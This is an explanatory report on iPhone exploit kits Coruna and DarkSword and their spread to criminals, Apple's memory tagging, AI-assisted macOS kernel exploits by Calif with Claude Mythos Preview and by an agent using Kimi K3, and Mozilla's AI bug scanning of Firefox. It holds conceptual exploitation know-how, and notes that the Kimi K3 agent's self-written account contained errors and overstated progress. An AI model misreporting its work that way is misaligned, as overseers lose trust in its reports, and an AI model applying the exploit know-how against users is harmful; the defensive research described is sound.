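Most attackers in the earlier cases chose their victims carefully, because every use of an exploit gives defenders a chance to capture it, and a captured exploit soon stops working on updated phones. In 2025 and 2026, two collections of iPhone exploits called Coruna and DarkSword reached much less careful attackers. Surveillance customers and a suspected Russian espionage group used both, and by late 2026 thieves were using them against anyone with an outdated iPhone.

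Coruna and DarkSword are exploit kits, which combine one or more chains with a program that checks what kind of phone has loaded a web page and runs the exploits that work on that phone. The victim has to open a page or be using a site or app that loads a malicious ad, so the kits are not zero-click in the way that FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS were, since those worked on phones that nobody was using.

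### Five chains in one kit

In February 2025 Google captured parts of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using against iPhones. By early 2026 Google had the whole exploit kit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes five full chains, with 23 exploits between them, for iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). According to SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks*, the mobile security company iVerify found the kit independently and published its analysis on the same day as Google, in March 2026.

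The kit has several alternatives for each step. Five exploits take control of memory in Safari's page-rendering process, five get around pointer authentication, two escape the sandbox, six help take over the kernel, and five defeat the protection around the page tables.

Apple kept removing flaws from Safari, but the kit's Safari exploits cover more than four years of iOS versions without a gap. The oldest works up to iOS 15.1.1. iOS 15.2 fixed the flaw it uses, and the next exploit works from 15.2 onwards. The same thing happens at 15.6, 16.2 and 16.6. Google's list doesn't show when the kit's developers obtained each flaw. They may have already had the next one when Apple released a patch, or they may have spent months finding or buying it afterwards.

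Google could not match the flaws used by 11 of the 23 exploits to entries in the CVE list, the public register of known flaws, so anyone relying on public records would have known about only about half of the kit. Google also could not name the iOS version that fixed the five pointer authentication bypasses.

When Google first saw Coruna, in February 2025, the kit was using a Safari flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024, so even the surveillance customer was using an n-day. That summer the suspected Russian group hid the same kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of online shops and local businesses, and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone regardless of location. *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit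 Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026) puts the number of phones compromised during 2025 in the thousands.

The criminals also once mistakenly put the debug version of the kit online, which helped Google. Its exploits were unprotected, and it still contained the developers' code names, including Coruna.

The kit's exploits come with detailed documentation in what Google judges to be native English. The programs that the criminals installed after a break-in search notes for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets and look for QR codes in pictures. Their log messages, by contrast, are in Chinese, and Google suspects that a language model wrote some of the comments, which contain emojis. Writing such programs takes far less skill than breaking into the kernel, for which the criminals could use the kit's exploits.

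### Who wrote Coruna

Google does not say who wrote the kit and says how it spread is "unclear", though it suspects an active market in second-hand zero-days. Starks (2026), in *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone*, goes further and links to an earlier CyberScoop article about suspected Russian hackers using "possible" US government-developed tools. The US origin is only an allegation, and native English is weak evidence for it, since English speakers write exploits in several countries.

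Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws from Operation Triangulation, the campaign whose exploits wrote to memory through undocumented hardware registers. Kaspersky made those flaws public in 2023, so others could have written new exploits for them, but Kaspersky attributes the kernel exploits in Triangulation and Coruna to the same developers. If Kaspersky is right, and if the FSB's unproven accusation that the NSA was behind Triangulation is true, at least part of Coruna came from the United States.

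### DarkSword

On 18 March 2026, Google, iVerify and the security company Lookout disclosed a second kit, DarkSword. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a single chain for iOS 18.4 to 18.7 that uses six flaws. The months in the table come from Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026).

| What the flaw is in | What the attackers gain | Apple's fix | Known use before the fix |
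|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine (for phones before iOS 18.6) | Memory of Safari's renderer | July 2025 | No |
| Kernel, memory management | A way from the graphics process into a media service | November 2025 | No |
| Kernel, file system | Control of the kernel | November 2025 | No |
| JavaScript engine (for iOS 18.6 and 18.7) | Memory of Safari's renderer | December 2025 | Yes |
| ANGLE, which Chrome also uses | A way from the renderer into the graphics process | December 2025 | Yes |
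| The loader that starts iOS programs | A way around pointer authentication | February 2026 | Yes |

The November update should have protected iPhones from this chain because it stopped the attackers from getting past the kernel, even though three of the flaws the chain used were still unpatched.

The last column records only what somebody observed, and the kit's developers may have had all six flaws earlier. Google first saw the kit in early November 2025. One part of it did not recognise iOS 18.7, which Apple had released in September, so Google thinks the developers may have written that part months earlier. If they were already using the kernel exploits then, those flaws were also zero-days, and nobody noticed while they were still unpatched.

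DarkSword's developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, including the spyware. Their code runs inside Apple's own JavaScript engine, which they load into other processes, so they don't need to break the page-table protection. Coruna runs unsigned machine code, which requires its five exploits against that protection. Google notes that DarkSword's approach takes more sophisticated programming. It also gave the developers one fewer flaw to find and made Apple's strongest protection of little use.

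### Buyers who did not understand the kit

Google saw three separate sets of DarkSword users. In November 2025 an unidentified group used it to attack people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, used it in Turkey later that month and in Malaysia in January 2026. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was adding DarkSword to Ukrainian websites by December 2025.

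The group in Saudi Arabia served the wrong exploit to some of its victims. It started with an exploit for iOS 18.4 and added one for iOS 18.6 several days later, but the script that was meant to choose between them then sent the new one to every phone. After a further update, every phone received the exploit for iOS 18.7. Other users of the kit didn't have these errors. Google suggests that they may have corrected the script themselves, or that this group may have received an early version that the kit's developers later fixed. Either way, the errors came with the kit, and the group failed to notice them.

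The suspected Russian group left clearer evidence that it didn't understand what it was using. The kit can mark a phone's browser to avoid attacking the same phone twice. The group's page set the mark but never checked it, and a Russian comment next to the code that set it indicates that the programmer didn't know whether the later stages still needed it. In March 2026 the group was also still using a version that supported iOS only up to 18.6, although others had supported 18.7 since November. PARS Defense was more competent. It encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone, and its script chose the right one.

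All three sets of users had nearly the same exploits, and Google believes all three built their delivery pages on code from the kit's unknown developers. Google names no seller or price, but a sale most likely explains how such different groups got the same kit. Writing the kit took rare skill, but users could misunderstand parts of it and still infect phones.

A patch may even encourage resale. Once Apple has fixed a flaw, an exploit for it no longer works against targets who keep their phones updated, so a spy has less reason to keep it secret. It still works on many other phones, which makes it useful to thieves. The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026) cites both kits as evidence of a second-hand market that serves groups with limited resources.

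Within a week of the March disclosure, someone put a newer version of DarkSword on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files were plain web pages and scripts that anyone could copy to a server in minutes. Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026) quotes iVerify's co-founder Matthias Frielingsdorf calling them "way too easy to repurpose". A capability margin can therefore matter long after it has disappeared, because once one highly skilled team, or one AI, produces a working chain, people with much less skill can copy it for years.

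### The patch gap

Apple had already fixed all six flaws when the kit appeared on GitHub. The attackers depended on the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation on a particular phone. Scanning Apple's code with any number of AIs would not have protected phones that lacked the fixes, because Apple already knew about the flaws.

Lookout and iVerify estimated that 220 to 270 million iPhones were still running vulnerable software in March 2026, Jacobs reports in *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk*. Some of them had missed more than half a year of updates. Android Authority, citing Apple, puts the vulnerable share at about a quarter of all active iPhones and iPads. That is probably too high for DarkSword, because the article counts iOS 15.8.7 and 16.7.15 as vulnerable, while Sözcü's *iPhone'ları delik deşik eden virüs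 yayılıyor* lists both among the updates with Apple's fixes.

Apple was also partly responsible for the delay. Many people had stayed on iOS 18 after Apple released iOS 26, its next major version. In April 2026 Apple released iOS 18.7.7 to protect them without requiring a move to iOS 26, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp starts logging out iPhone users on older iOS versions* (2026). This came five months after Google first saw the attacks and weeks after the kit had leaked. People who dislike a new design or worry about an old phone's speed have less reason to refuse a small security fix than a major upgrade.

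Some evidence suggests that faster updates help. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' iPhones and 0.7 per 1,000 in companies. iVerify attributes the difference partly to enforced updates and partly to security software on the phones and company networks, but the figures don't separate these causes. People who scan their phones may already suspect an infection, so the rate among all iPhone owners could be lower. iVerify sells protection against such attacks, and it would say only that it had tested hundreds of thousands of phones.

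### Criminals extend the kits

After the leak, other programmers began to modify DarkSword. In August 2026 iVerify found a modified version, which it named P7, on a customer's phone. According to Digital Trends' *DarkSword returns with a nastier trick*, P7's makers were skilled. P7 checks the attackers' server for new commands every 15 seconds, sorts stolen passwords on the phone before sending them, and omits the log messages that had exposed earlier versions. These changes improved the spyware but did not add a new way into iOS. Elbalad's *قد لا تشعر بالاختراق.. DarkSword تعود بنسخة أكثر تخفيا لسرقة أسرار آيفون* mentions that the attackers' server held traces of two further flaws, but Apple had fixed both in 2025.

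Elbalad also reports that in September iVerify saw several attempts to make DarkSword work on iOS 26, probably with the help of language models, and that all of them failed. Apple didn't fix the two kernel flaws in iOS 26 until version 26.1. The criminals might have needed only to adapt DarkSword's existing exploits to attack a phone running iOS 26.0, but they would have needed at least one new flaw to attack later versions. Nobody has said which versions they were targeting, which models they used or how hard they tried, and iVerify could only count the attempts it came across. The failures are therefore weak evidence about what AI can do.

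### The campaigns of October and November 2026

Criminals also found ways to reach far more people with the kits. On 22 October iVerify and the web security company Report URI described an operation called DeadTag. Websites often load small scripts from other companies, for example to count visitors, and keep requesting them after those companies have closed and let their web addresses expire. DeadTag bought expired addresses, which let it control the scripts that websites loaded from them. It then sold the visitor traffic to other criminals, some of whom sent the visitors to Coruna or DarkSword.

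Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) reports that thousands of websites loaded code from more than 660 such addresses, and that Report URI put the websites' combined traffic at 135 million visits a month. The researchers did not say how many phones were infected. Only some visitors would have reached an exploit, and only those with an outdated iPhone were at risk. One page checked for iOS 18.4.0 to 18.7.2 before it launched DarkSword, although Apple had fixed both kernel flaws in 18.7.2.

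The same article describes an infection that began on an employee's iPhone while an Instagram ad was loading. The employee worked at a financial institution and had only scrolled past the ad, which was about football, according to ETV Bharat's *Hackers Use Spyware Ads To Turn 6,600 Genuine Websites* (2026). Such an attack is close to zero-click, because the victim taps nothing and has no reason to be suspicious. But the owner still has to be using an app that shows the ad, so the attacker can't choose a phone number and break in while the owner is asleep.

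A week earlier, the Citizen Lab had described AdFection, a separate system that delivered government-backed spyware through ads (Engadget's *CitizenLab details new spyware triggered by online advertising*).

Another large criminal operation created its own ads. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, traced more than 480 advertising domains to it between 12 May and 17 November, with targets in over 47 countries. Tapping an ad on a vulnerable iPhone infected the phone as soon as the page loaded. The operators supplied advertising accounts, pages that hid their purpose from inspectors, and a program that matched each phone to a kit, but they did not write the exploits. In November they left their source code exposed on a server. It included a system that credited each stolen cryptocurrency wallet to the ad campaign that had brought in the victim.

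The exposed program divides iOS versions from 13.0 to 26 among four kits. Coruna and DarkSword don't cover the versions between 17.2.1 and 18.4, which a third kit, SilkPath, is supposed to attack. A fourth, GhostWave, is meant for phones with the DarkSword fixes, and one of its files is labelled for iOS 26.3. Roshan and Stein did not find that file or SilkPath's exploit files in the exposed code. If these files exist and work, the criminals can attack phones that have the DarkSword fixes. The names could also be placeholders for exploits that the operators hoped to buy.

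On 16 November other criminals hijacked scripts from Optimizely, a company whose code runs on many large websites. Mint's *WhatsApp to log out iPhone users running outdated iOS versions* reports that the attack could have affected at least 178 organisations, including CNN, Zoom and IKEA. According to Roshan and Stein, the scripts stole card details, replaced cryptocurrency addresses and sent iPhones to the same two kits.

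A campaign that became public in early November also attacked Chrome on Android. Adam Boynton of Jamf, a company that manages Apple devices for businesses, pointed out that the campaign used only flaws that vendors had already patched. He expects AI to make such chains easier to build but saw no sign that AI was involved in this one (Sellers, 2026, *New hacking campaign targets iOS and Android devices through zero-click attacks*).

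Criminals accounted for three quarters of the spyware that iVerify detected in 2026, but Starks reports that the overall infection rate held relatively steady that year. If the leak had greatly increased the danger to the average phone owner, the rate should have risen. But iVerify could have missed infections, because restarting a phone removes DarkSword and can erase its traces. Apple had not warned any of the owners whose phones iVerify found infected with either kit. It designed its warnings for people singled out by states and spyware companies, and attackers now use the kits on people almost at random.

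### WhatsApp requires the update

On 30 November WhatsApp announced that it was logging people out if their iPhones showed signs of compromise and requiring them to update iOS before they could sign in again. It planned to extend the requirement over the following weeks to everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS and to all new accounts. Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, had warned a few days earlier that attackers were hacking iPhones "on a massive scale".

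WhatsApp did not say which iOS versions were vulnerable, who was behind the attacks or how many people they affected. Mint reports that WhatsApp named Coruna and DarkSword, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026), on which Mint relies, says only that a link to the kits is likely.

An attacker who controls an iPhone can read its WhatsApp messages and take over the account, even though the flaws were not in WhatsApp. WhatsApp can also pressure owners in a way that an Apple notification cannot, because many people would rather install an update than lose their messages. Owners of old phones may not have to buy new ones. The Free Press Journal's *'Update Your iOS Today'* notes that Apple's latest updates to iOS 15 protect against the web attacks it warned about in March, and that models as old as the iPhone 6s can install them.

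If WhatsApp enforces the rule, it could close much of the patch gap that these campaigns depended on, but the rule can't protect anyone from a flaw that Apple hasn't yet fixed. Scott Helme, the Report URI researcher who traced DeadTag, has seen signs that the attackers are preparing to switch to such flaws, according to ETV Bharat.

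## Apple's memory tagging and the exploit built with Claude Mythos Preview (2026)

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. A patch fixes one flaw, and only on the phones that install it, but Apple designed this protection to make most memory corruption useless to attackers even where flaws remain. Eight months later, a small security company called Calif announced that it had bypassed the protection on a Mac with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic.

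### How the allocators and tags work together

An attacker who corrupts memory usually wants a program to treat one piece of memory as two different things. In a use-after-free, for example, a program releases a block that held the address of a function but keeps a pointer to the block. If the attacker can get the program to store text from a message in the same place, and the program then uses the old pointer, it treats the text as an address. An overflow has a similar effect because data from one block runs into a neighbouring block that the program uses for something else.

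Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains how the company's allocators, the code that hands out memory, make both attacks harder by keeping different kinds of data apart. If a block of memory held addresses, the allocator reuses it only for similar data, so an old pointer no longer leads to the attacker's text. Apple added such an allocator to the kernel in iOS 15 and to other programs in iOS 17, so older iPhones benefit too. But the allocators can separate data only by memory page, which is 16 kilobytes on an iPhone. Many small blocks of similar data share a page, so an overflow can still spill from one block into the next.

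Tags close this gap because the allocator gives neighbouring small blocks different tags and puts each block's tag into the pointer the program receives. If three neighbouring blocks have the tags 3, 7 and 12, a pointer with tag 7 works anywhere in the middle block, but a write past the end reaches memory tagged 12, and the system stops the program. If the program releases the middle block and the allocator reuses it, the block gets a new tag, perhaps 5. The old pointer still carries 7, so it no longer works. Each failed attempt also leaves a log entry, which may help defenders notice an attack.

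Arm's original version of memory tagging was weaker than Apple's. In one mode the processor reported a mismatch only after a delay, which gave attackers time to act, so Apple uses only immediate checks. The original also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on a revised specification, released in 2022, that makes it much harder for attackers to overflow from tagged memory into untagged memory.

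Memory tagging doesn't help if attackers can learn the tags. Processors guess which instructions come next and start on them early, and even a wrong guess can change the timing of later work in ways an attacker can measure. Researchers have used such effects to bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel on Google's Pixel phones. Apple says tags on its chips cannot influence these guesses. It also limits what attackers can reach with Spectre V1, an older technique that exploits the same guesses. Apple estimates that attackers would typically need at least 25 suitable places in the code to make an attack work more than 95% of the time. The monitor that protects the page tables also protects the stored tags.

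Checking tags takes time, so Apple uses them only for the small blocks that the allocators cannot separate. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. App developers can switch it on for their own apps, which matters because spyware often arrives through messaging apps.

### Apple's tests against real chains

Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. It tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's systems so that they would work on a protected device. Apple has published a chart of six of these chains, showing which steps the allocators or the tags block. The attackers had no reason to plan for tags when they built the old chains, so the team also picked the recent flaws it thought most likely to survive the protections and listed every way to exploit them.

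It could not get any of the old chains working again, even after replacing the blocked flaws with new ones. Attackers can normally swap one memory corruption flaw for another, so a patch forces them to replace only one part of a chain. Intellexa, for example, used a single framework with five different flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Apple expects that attackers who lose one step under Memory Integrity Enforcement will often have to start again with entirely new flaws.

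Apple acknowledged that some flaws survive memory tagging, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block, as in the Dolby decoder. It called them extremely rare and said the few effects its team could still produce were too unreliable to build an attack on.

Apple ran these tests on its own product, using exploit chains it chose, and outsiders cannot check how hard its team tried. But the team had the source code, prototype hardware and five years, which no spyware vendor has. Its failure is good evidence that the known techniques stopped working. It is weaker evidence about techniques that nobody had yet thought of, and Apple wrote that "there's no such thing as perfect security".

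### Changing values instead of code addresses

Most exploits at some point redirect the program to code the attacker chooses, usually by replacing a function's address. Apple uses pointer authentication mainly to stop this.

A data-only attack leaves such addresses alone and changes other values the program works with. The program still runs its own code in the order its developers intended. A kernel, for example, records which user each process belongs to. If an attacker could change that record from an ordinary user's number to root's, the kernel's checks would run correctly but treat the process as root's. Pointer authentication would not detect the change, because no signed address had been altered.

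Memory tags are still an obstacle, since the attacker has to change the value. But the processor only checks whether a pointer's tag matches that of the memory it points to. It doesn't check whether the value is correct or whether the program is treating the record as the right kind. If an attacker can trick the kernel into making the change through a correctly tagged pointer, the check passes. One way to do this is to exploit a type confusion, a flaw that makes a program treat one kind of record as another. An overflow within a single block also passes, because the whole block has the same tag.

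Data-only attacks are hard to build. The attacker has to find a value that the kernel trusts, learn its address and change it without crashing the machine. Vendors also know which values attackers most want to change and can give them extra protection.

### Two flaws and about five days

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a handful of companies, including Calif, early access to Mythos Preview. According to TechRadar's *This work is a glimpse of what is coming*, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws and write working exploits.

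Calif's Bruce Dang found two flaws in macOS on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and by 1 May they had a working exploit. Calif describes it as a data-only attack that gains root access from an ordinary user account on a physical M5 Mac running macOS 26.4.1 with kernel Memory Integrity Enforcement active. The company believes it was the first public macOS kernel exploit on such hardware. Calif gave Apple its report in person, partly so that it would not get lost among other submissions, and announced the result on 14 May without technical details.

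Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* explained the flaws when Apple released the fixes on 27 July. Both were in the code that connects a Mac to shared folders on a server. Exploiting either one required the Mac to connect to a malicious server, which an attacker can arrange from an ordinary account.

The first flaw was a type confusion in the code for SMB, a common file-sharing protocol. The Mac requested one kind of information from the server and prepared a record to receive it. The kernel then used the label in the reply to decide what kind of record it had prepared, without checking the reply against the request. A malicious server could therefore make the kernel treat the record as a different kind and use a number supplied by the attacker as a memory address.

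The second flaw, in the code for the WebDAV protocol, leaked parts of the kernel's memory. The kernel set aside space for a piece of a file and requested the data from the server. If the server reported success but sent nothing, the kernel still passed on the full amount, made up of whatever data was left in that space.

Neither flaw was an overflow or a use-after-free, the two kinds of error Apple used to explain its tags. In the WebDAV case, the kernel read no memory beyond what it had properly reserved for the purpose, so there was no mismatch to detect. The SMB flaw also began with the kernel reading its own record. Getting from there to root still required bypassing the other defences, and Calif left that part out of its July post as a challenge for others.

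Calif planned to present its method at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and then publish a full report, which it had said in May ran to 55 pages. By mid-November it had not added the report to its list of Apple research, so how the exploit used the flaws to gain root access remains less well documented than the flaws themselves.

### Finding the flaws was the easier part

Both flaws were in code that Apple publishes, and both were familiar kinds of mistake. Calif says this is why Mythos Preview found them quickly.

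Other people found the SMB flaw too. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) credits it to Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", two researchers at Cisco Talos and three other finders. Calif had not yet said publicly where the flaw was, so these discoveries were probably independent. Another kernel flaw in the same update has more than 15 credits. Apple does not say how many of the finders used AI or when each reported. Still, many people were evidently searching the same code and finding the same flaws.

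Apple says the SMB flaw could crash the system and the WebDAV flaw could leak kernel memory. Neither description suggests that the two together could give an attacker root. Android made a similar misjudgement with the Pixel 9, when it rated two flaws as moderate because each seemed limited on its own. Apple's wording may understate what its engineers knew, since Calif had already given them the exploit. But someone who had found only the SMB flaw would probably have reached a similar conclusion.

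Calif therefore stood out for its ability to exploit the flaws it found. A mitigation like Apple's makes many flaws useless to attackers, but it also makes exploitation skill more valuable, because an expert may see a way in where others see only a crash. The title of Calif's Black Hat talk refers to building on the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities. If this means that the protection blocked most of the flaws the team tried, Apple was broadly right about its effectiveness. Calif calls the pair of flaws "especially, though not uniquely, powerful", so it evidently thinks others would also work.

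As with FORCEDENTRY, Apple could have offset that advantage by fixing such flaws without waiting for proof, but only if it had acted faster. Apple released the fixes about eleven weeks after the meeting with Calif, and at least five separate parties knew about the SMB flaw before then.

Some accounts confuse these flaws with one that Apple fixed earlier, in macOS 26.5. The notes for that update, reproduced on the Full Disclosure mailing list, credit Calif and Claude with finding an integer overflow in the kernel. Calif announced its exploit three days after the update, but ironPeak, a security blog, points out that the overflow was a different flaw. Macs remained vulnerable to the exploit until macOS 26.6.

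### How much the exploit proves

The exploit needed an account on the Mac, so the attacker was already running programs there and could make repeated attempts. A spyware customer who sends an iMessage to an iPhone starts with neither advantage, and would first have to take over the program that opens the message, which may have its own memory tags. Apple says that attackers run into its protection early in an attack, when they can still do very little. Calif's exploit, which corresponds to the last part of a phone chain, did not test that claim.

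Calif also has not shown that a restricted process on an iPhone could reach the same file-sharing code. An iPhone runs only signed programs, while macOS is built to run any code, so root access is more useful to an intruder on a Mac than on an iPhone.

It is also hard to say how much the model contributed. Calif writes that Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout, but that getting past a new mitigation without people "can be tricky" and that its own experts were needed for that step. Apple credits the SMB flaw to Calif and Claude, but the WebDAV flaw to Dang alone. Apple may have left Claude out deliberately, since the same update credits Dang and Claude for a different WebDAV flaw. But credits are a rough guide, and Calif says the model helped with both the SMB flaw and the one credited to Dang alone.

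Nobody ran the same project without the model, so the time it saved is unknown. Project Zero needed three weeks to build a basic exploit for the Pixel 9's BigWave driver, on a phone where address randomisation did not work and memory tagging was off. Calif was faster, taking five or six days against a better-defended system, but the two projects exploited different flaws. Calif had also already been exploring how AI could help build exploits that work despite memory tags, and in mid-April it published an article on using Claude to take apart a Safari exploit for iPhones and adapt it to a Mac. Calif sells AI security services, so it has a reason to stress both the difficulty of the task and the speed of the work.

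Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) calls the Wall Street Journal's coverage "heavy on hyperbole" and treats getting around Memory Integrity Enforcement as the real achievement. That seems right. The exploit shows that a small expert team with a very capable model could defeat Apple's newest kernel protection within months of its release, but not that the model could have done so alone or that anyone can now break into a new iPhone with a message.

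### Kimi K3 tries the same flaws

Calif had invited people, AI systems and mixed teams to build their own exploit from the published flaws. Dang challenged the security researcher Matt Suiche by name. Suiche had his AI agent try it with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Willison notes that Moonshot had just released the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

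*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) reports that after 43 hours of active work and an estimated 8.8 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the agent could write a small value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory. It confirmed this in three ways. It could also read small pieces of kernel memory and worked out the kernel's location on nine separate starts of the system, but it did not get root access.

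| | Calif with Mythos Preview | Suiche with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the flaws | Found by the team with the model's help | Published by Calif |
| People's part | Three named specialists built the exploit with the model | One reviewer commented on the agent's progress |
| Main target | Physical M5 Mac, macOS 26.4.1 | Virtual machine, macOS 26.5.2 |
| Reported time | About five days from flaws to finished exploit | 43 active hours spread over eight days |
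| Result | Root | Verified memory write, no root |

The two efforts differ in too many ways to measure the gap between a leading model and an open one. Kimi K3 did not have to find the flaws, which made its task easier. Calif had specialists to take over where its model struggled. Suiche's agent reports that he left the technical choices to it and acted as a reviewer. Some of his comments did guide it, such as when he told it that an approach was a dead end and that it should look at the crash logs.

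The virtual machine, a simulated computer running on Suiche's Mac, also affected the result. To go further, the agent needed an address that changed every time the system started, and it looked for it in the memory that the WebDAV flaw revealed. That memory tends to contain useful leftover data on a busy physical Mac, but it was mostly empty in the quiet virtual machine. The agent spent about two days restarting the system and trying again. It might have got past this point on a physical Mac.

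In another respect, the virtual machine may have been the easier target. The agent's list of active protections includes address randomisation and pointer authentication, but not memory tagging. If tagging was off, the run did not test the part of Apple's defence that Calif had set out to beat.

The agent wrote the account of its own work, and nobody else has published a check of it. The account calls macOS 26.5.2 the latest version, although Apple had released 26.6 the day before the work began. It also says that Apple's Page Protection Layer blocked one of the agent's approaches, but according to Apple a newer monitor has replaced that layer on M2 and later chips. These errors don't cast much doubt on the memory write, for which the agent describes its checks in detail, but they are a reason for caution about its claim that the rest of the way to root is "real but boring". The agent had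 already found that it could not change the records of which user a process belongs to, because the kernel cannot overwrite the memory that holds them, and that the most useful pointers are signed. It had ideas for getting around these obstacles but had not shown that any of them worked.

Even so, the partial result would have helped a defender. An Apple engineer who saw a controlled write to kernel memory would not have filed the SMB flaw as a mere crash. A model that cannot finish an exploit may still get far enough to show which flaws need fixing first, and Kimi K3 got that far with little human help. The agent adds that models from Anthropic and OpenAI would have refused the work early on. Refusals would also hinder defenders testing their own systems, unless the companies grant them exceptions, as Anthropic did for Calif.

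Suiche promised a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution, but he had not added it to his list of posts by early September.

### Later work on Apple's newest devices

No other detailed attempt at Calif's challenge seems to have become public by late November 2026. Researchers have reported other ways into current Apple systems, some of which avoid memory corruption. On 6 August Apple fixed a flaw in the Mac's Screen Sharing feature that let someone on the network log in without valid credentials (*About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1*, 2026). Four days later Calif published *Password Fiction*, about two exploits that gave root access to a Mac over the network without a login, and put the time involved at four hours. If these exploits relied on similar login errors, as the title hints, avoiding Apple's memory protection took far less time than defeating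 it.

The security researcher Stefan Esser plans to present a more ambitious result at Black Hat Asia. The abstract, quoted in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026), concerns exclaves, compartments that Apple keeps separate from the main kernel so that an attacker who controls the kernel still cannot reach them. Esser's team wanted to control the light that shows when the camera is on. The team began with one flaw that worked only on older devices. An AI agent, working in a research environment the team had built, then kept finding more flaws until the team could run its own code on the newest devices too.

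If the talk confirms this, an AI agent will have helped extend an attack from older Apple hardware to the current generation. The only source so far is a short announcement by the people who did the work. The abstract does not name the model, describe the flaws or indicate whether memory tagging was an obstacle.

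## Firefox and Chrome scanned by AI (2025–2026): what defenders gained

Calif used Claude Mythos Preview to attack a Mac through flaws Apple had not yet fixed. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used early access to the same model to search its own code for flaws. Anthropic was then giving the model only to selected organisations, so for a time Mozilla probably had a better tool than most of Firefox's attackers.

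### From 22 flaws to 271

The work began as a test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers chose Firefox because it is complex, heavily tested and open source. The model first reproduced many old Firefox flaws, but it might have read about those in training, so the researchers asked it to find new ones. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. The first, a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, took twenty minutes to find. While the researchers were checking and reporting it, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Anthropic writes that the researchers eventually scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports.

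Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* confirms the count and rates 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities as high severity. The other 90 reports described lesser bugs, some of a kind that fuzzers also find. Each of the first reports came with a small test case that reproduced the problem, and Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes within hours. Firefox 148 fixed all 22.

Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, as its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains. Its earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false alarms because those models only read the code. In the new system, Mozilla gives the model part of the code, tells it that there is a bug in it, and lets it write and run a test that triggers the bug. This filters out suspected bugs that can't be reproduced. To look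 for sandbox escapes, the model may also rewrite the code of the sandboxed process, which simulates an attacker who has already taken over that process. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and track each bug until a fix ships.

With Mythos Preview, this search found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger them. Another 80 were moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low. Anthropic describes its 14 high-severity finds as almost a fifth of those that Mozilla fixed in 2025, so Mozilla fixed a little over 70 that year, less than half the number in this one release.

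Counting all sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the difference between the two models. Jacobs compares the figures in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, but Anthropic ran the first search, and Mozilla ran the second with a system it had been improving for weeks. Mozilla credits both the better model and the better system. The 22 also exclude the many flaws Mozilla had found by running Opus 4.6 in its own system.

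### What the fuzzers had missed

Mozilla published a sample of the reports, and several of the flaws were very old. They included a 20-year-old error in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, and a 15-year-old flaw in the code for a simple form element.

A third involved table cells, which can span several rows. A span of zero means all the remaining rows in that section. Firefox limits the span, but a zero in a table with more than 65,535 rows bypassed the limit and overflowed a 16-bit field, which can't hold a larger number. Fuzzers had missed this for years, probably for much the same reason as the WebP flaw.

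Some of the flaws would not have crashed anything. One let a compromised renderer send a wallpaper image to Firefox's privileged process, which would decode it outside the sandbox. To exploit this, an attacker would still have needed a flaw in an image decoder. Apple had made a similar mistake when it let a process outside BlastDoor decode GIFs, and NSO found it first. Mozilla notes that finding the wallpaper flaw required reasoning about which inputs the privileged process should trust, which is hard to automate with older tools.

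After years of fuzzing and expert review, Firefox still contained hundreds of flaws that looked exploitable, and a new method exposed them within weeks. Fuzzing was still useful. In April, Mozilla's staff found 111 flaws beyond the 271, about a third of them through fuzzing and other established techniques.

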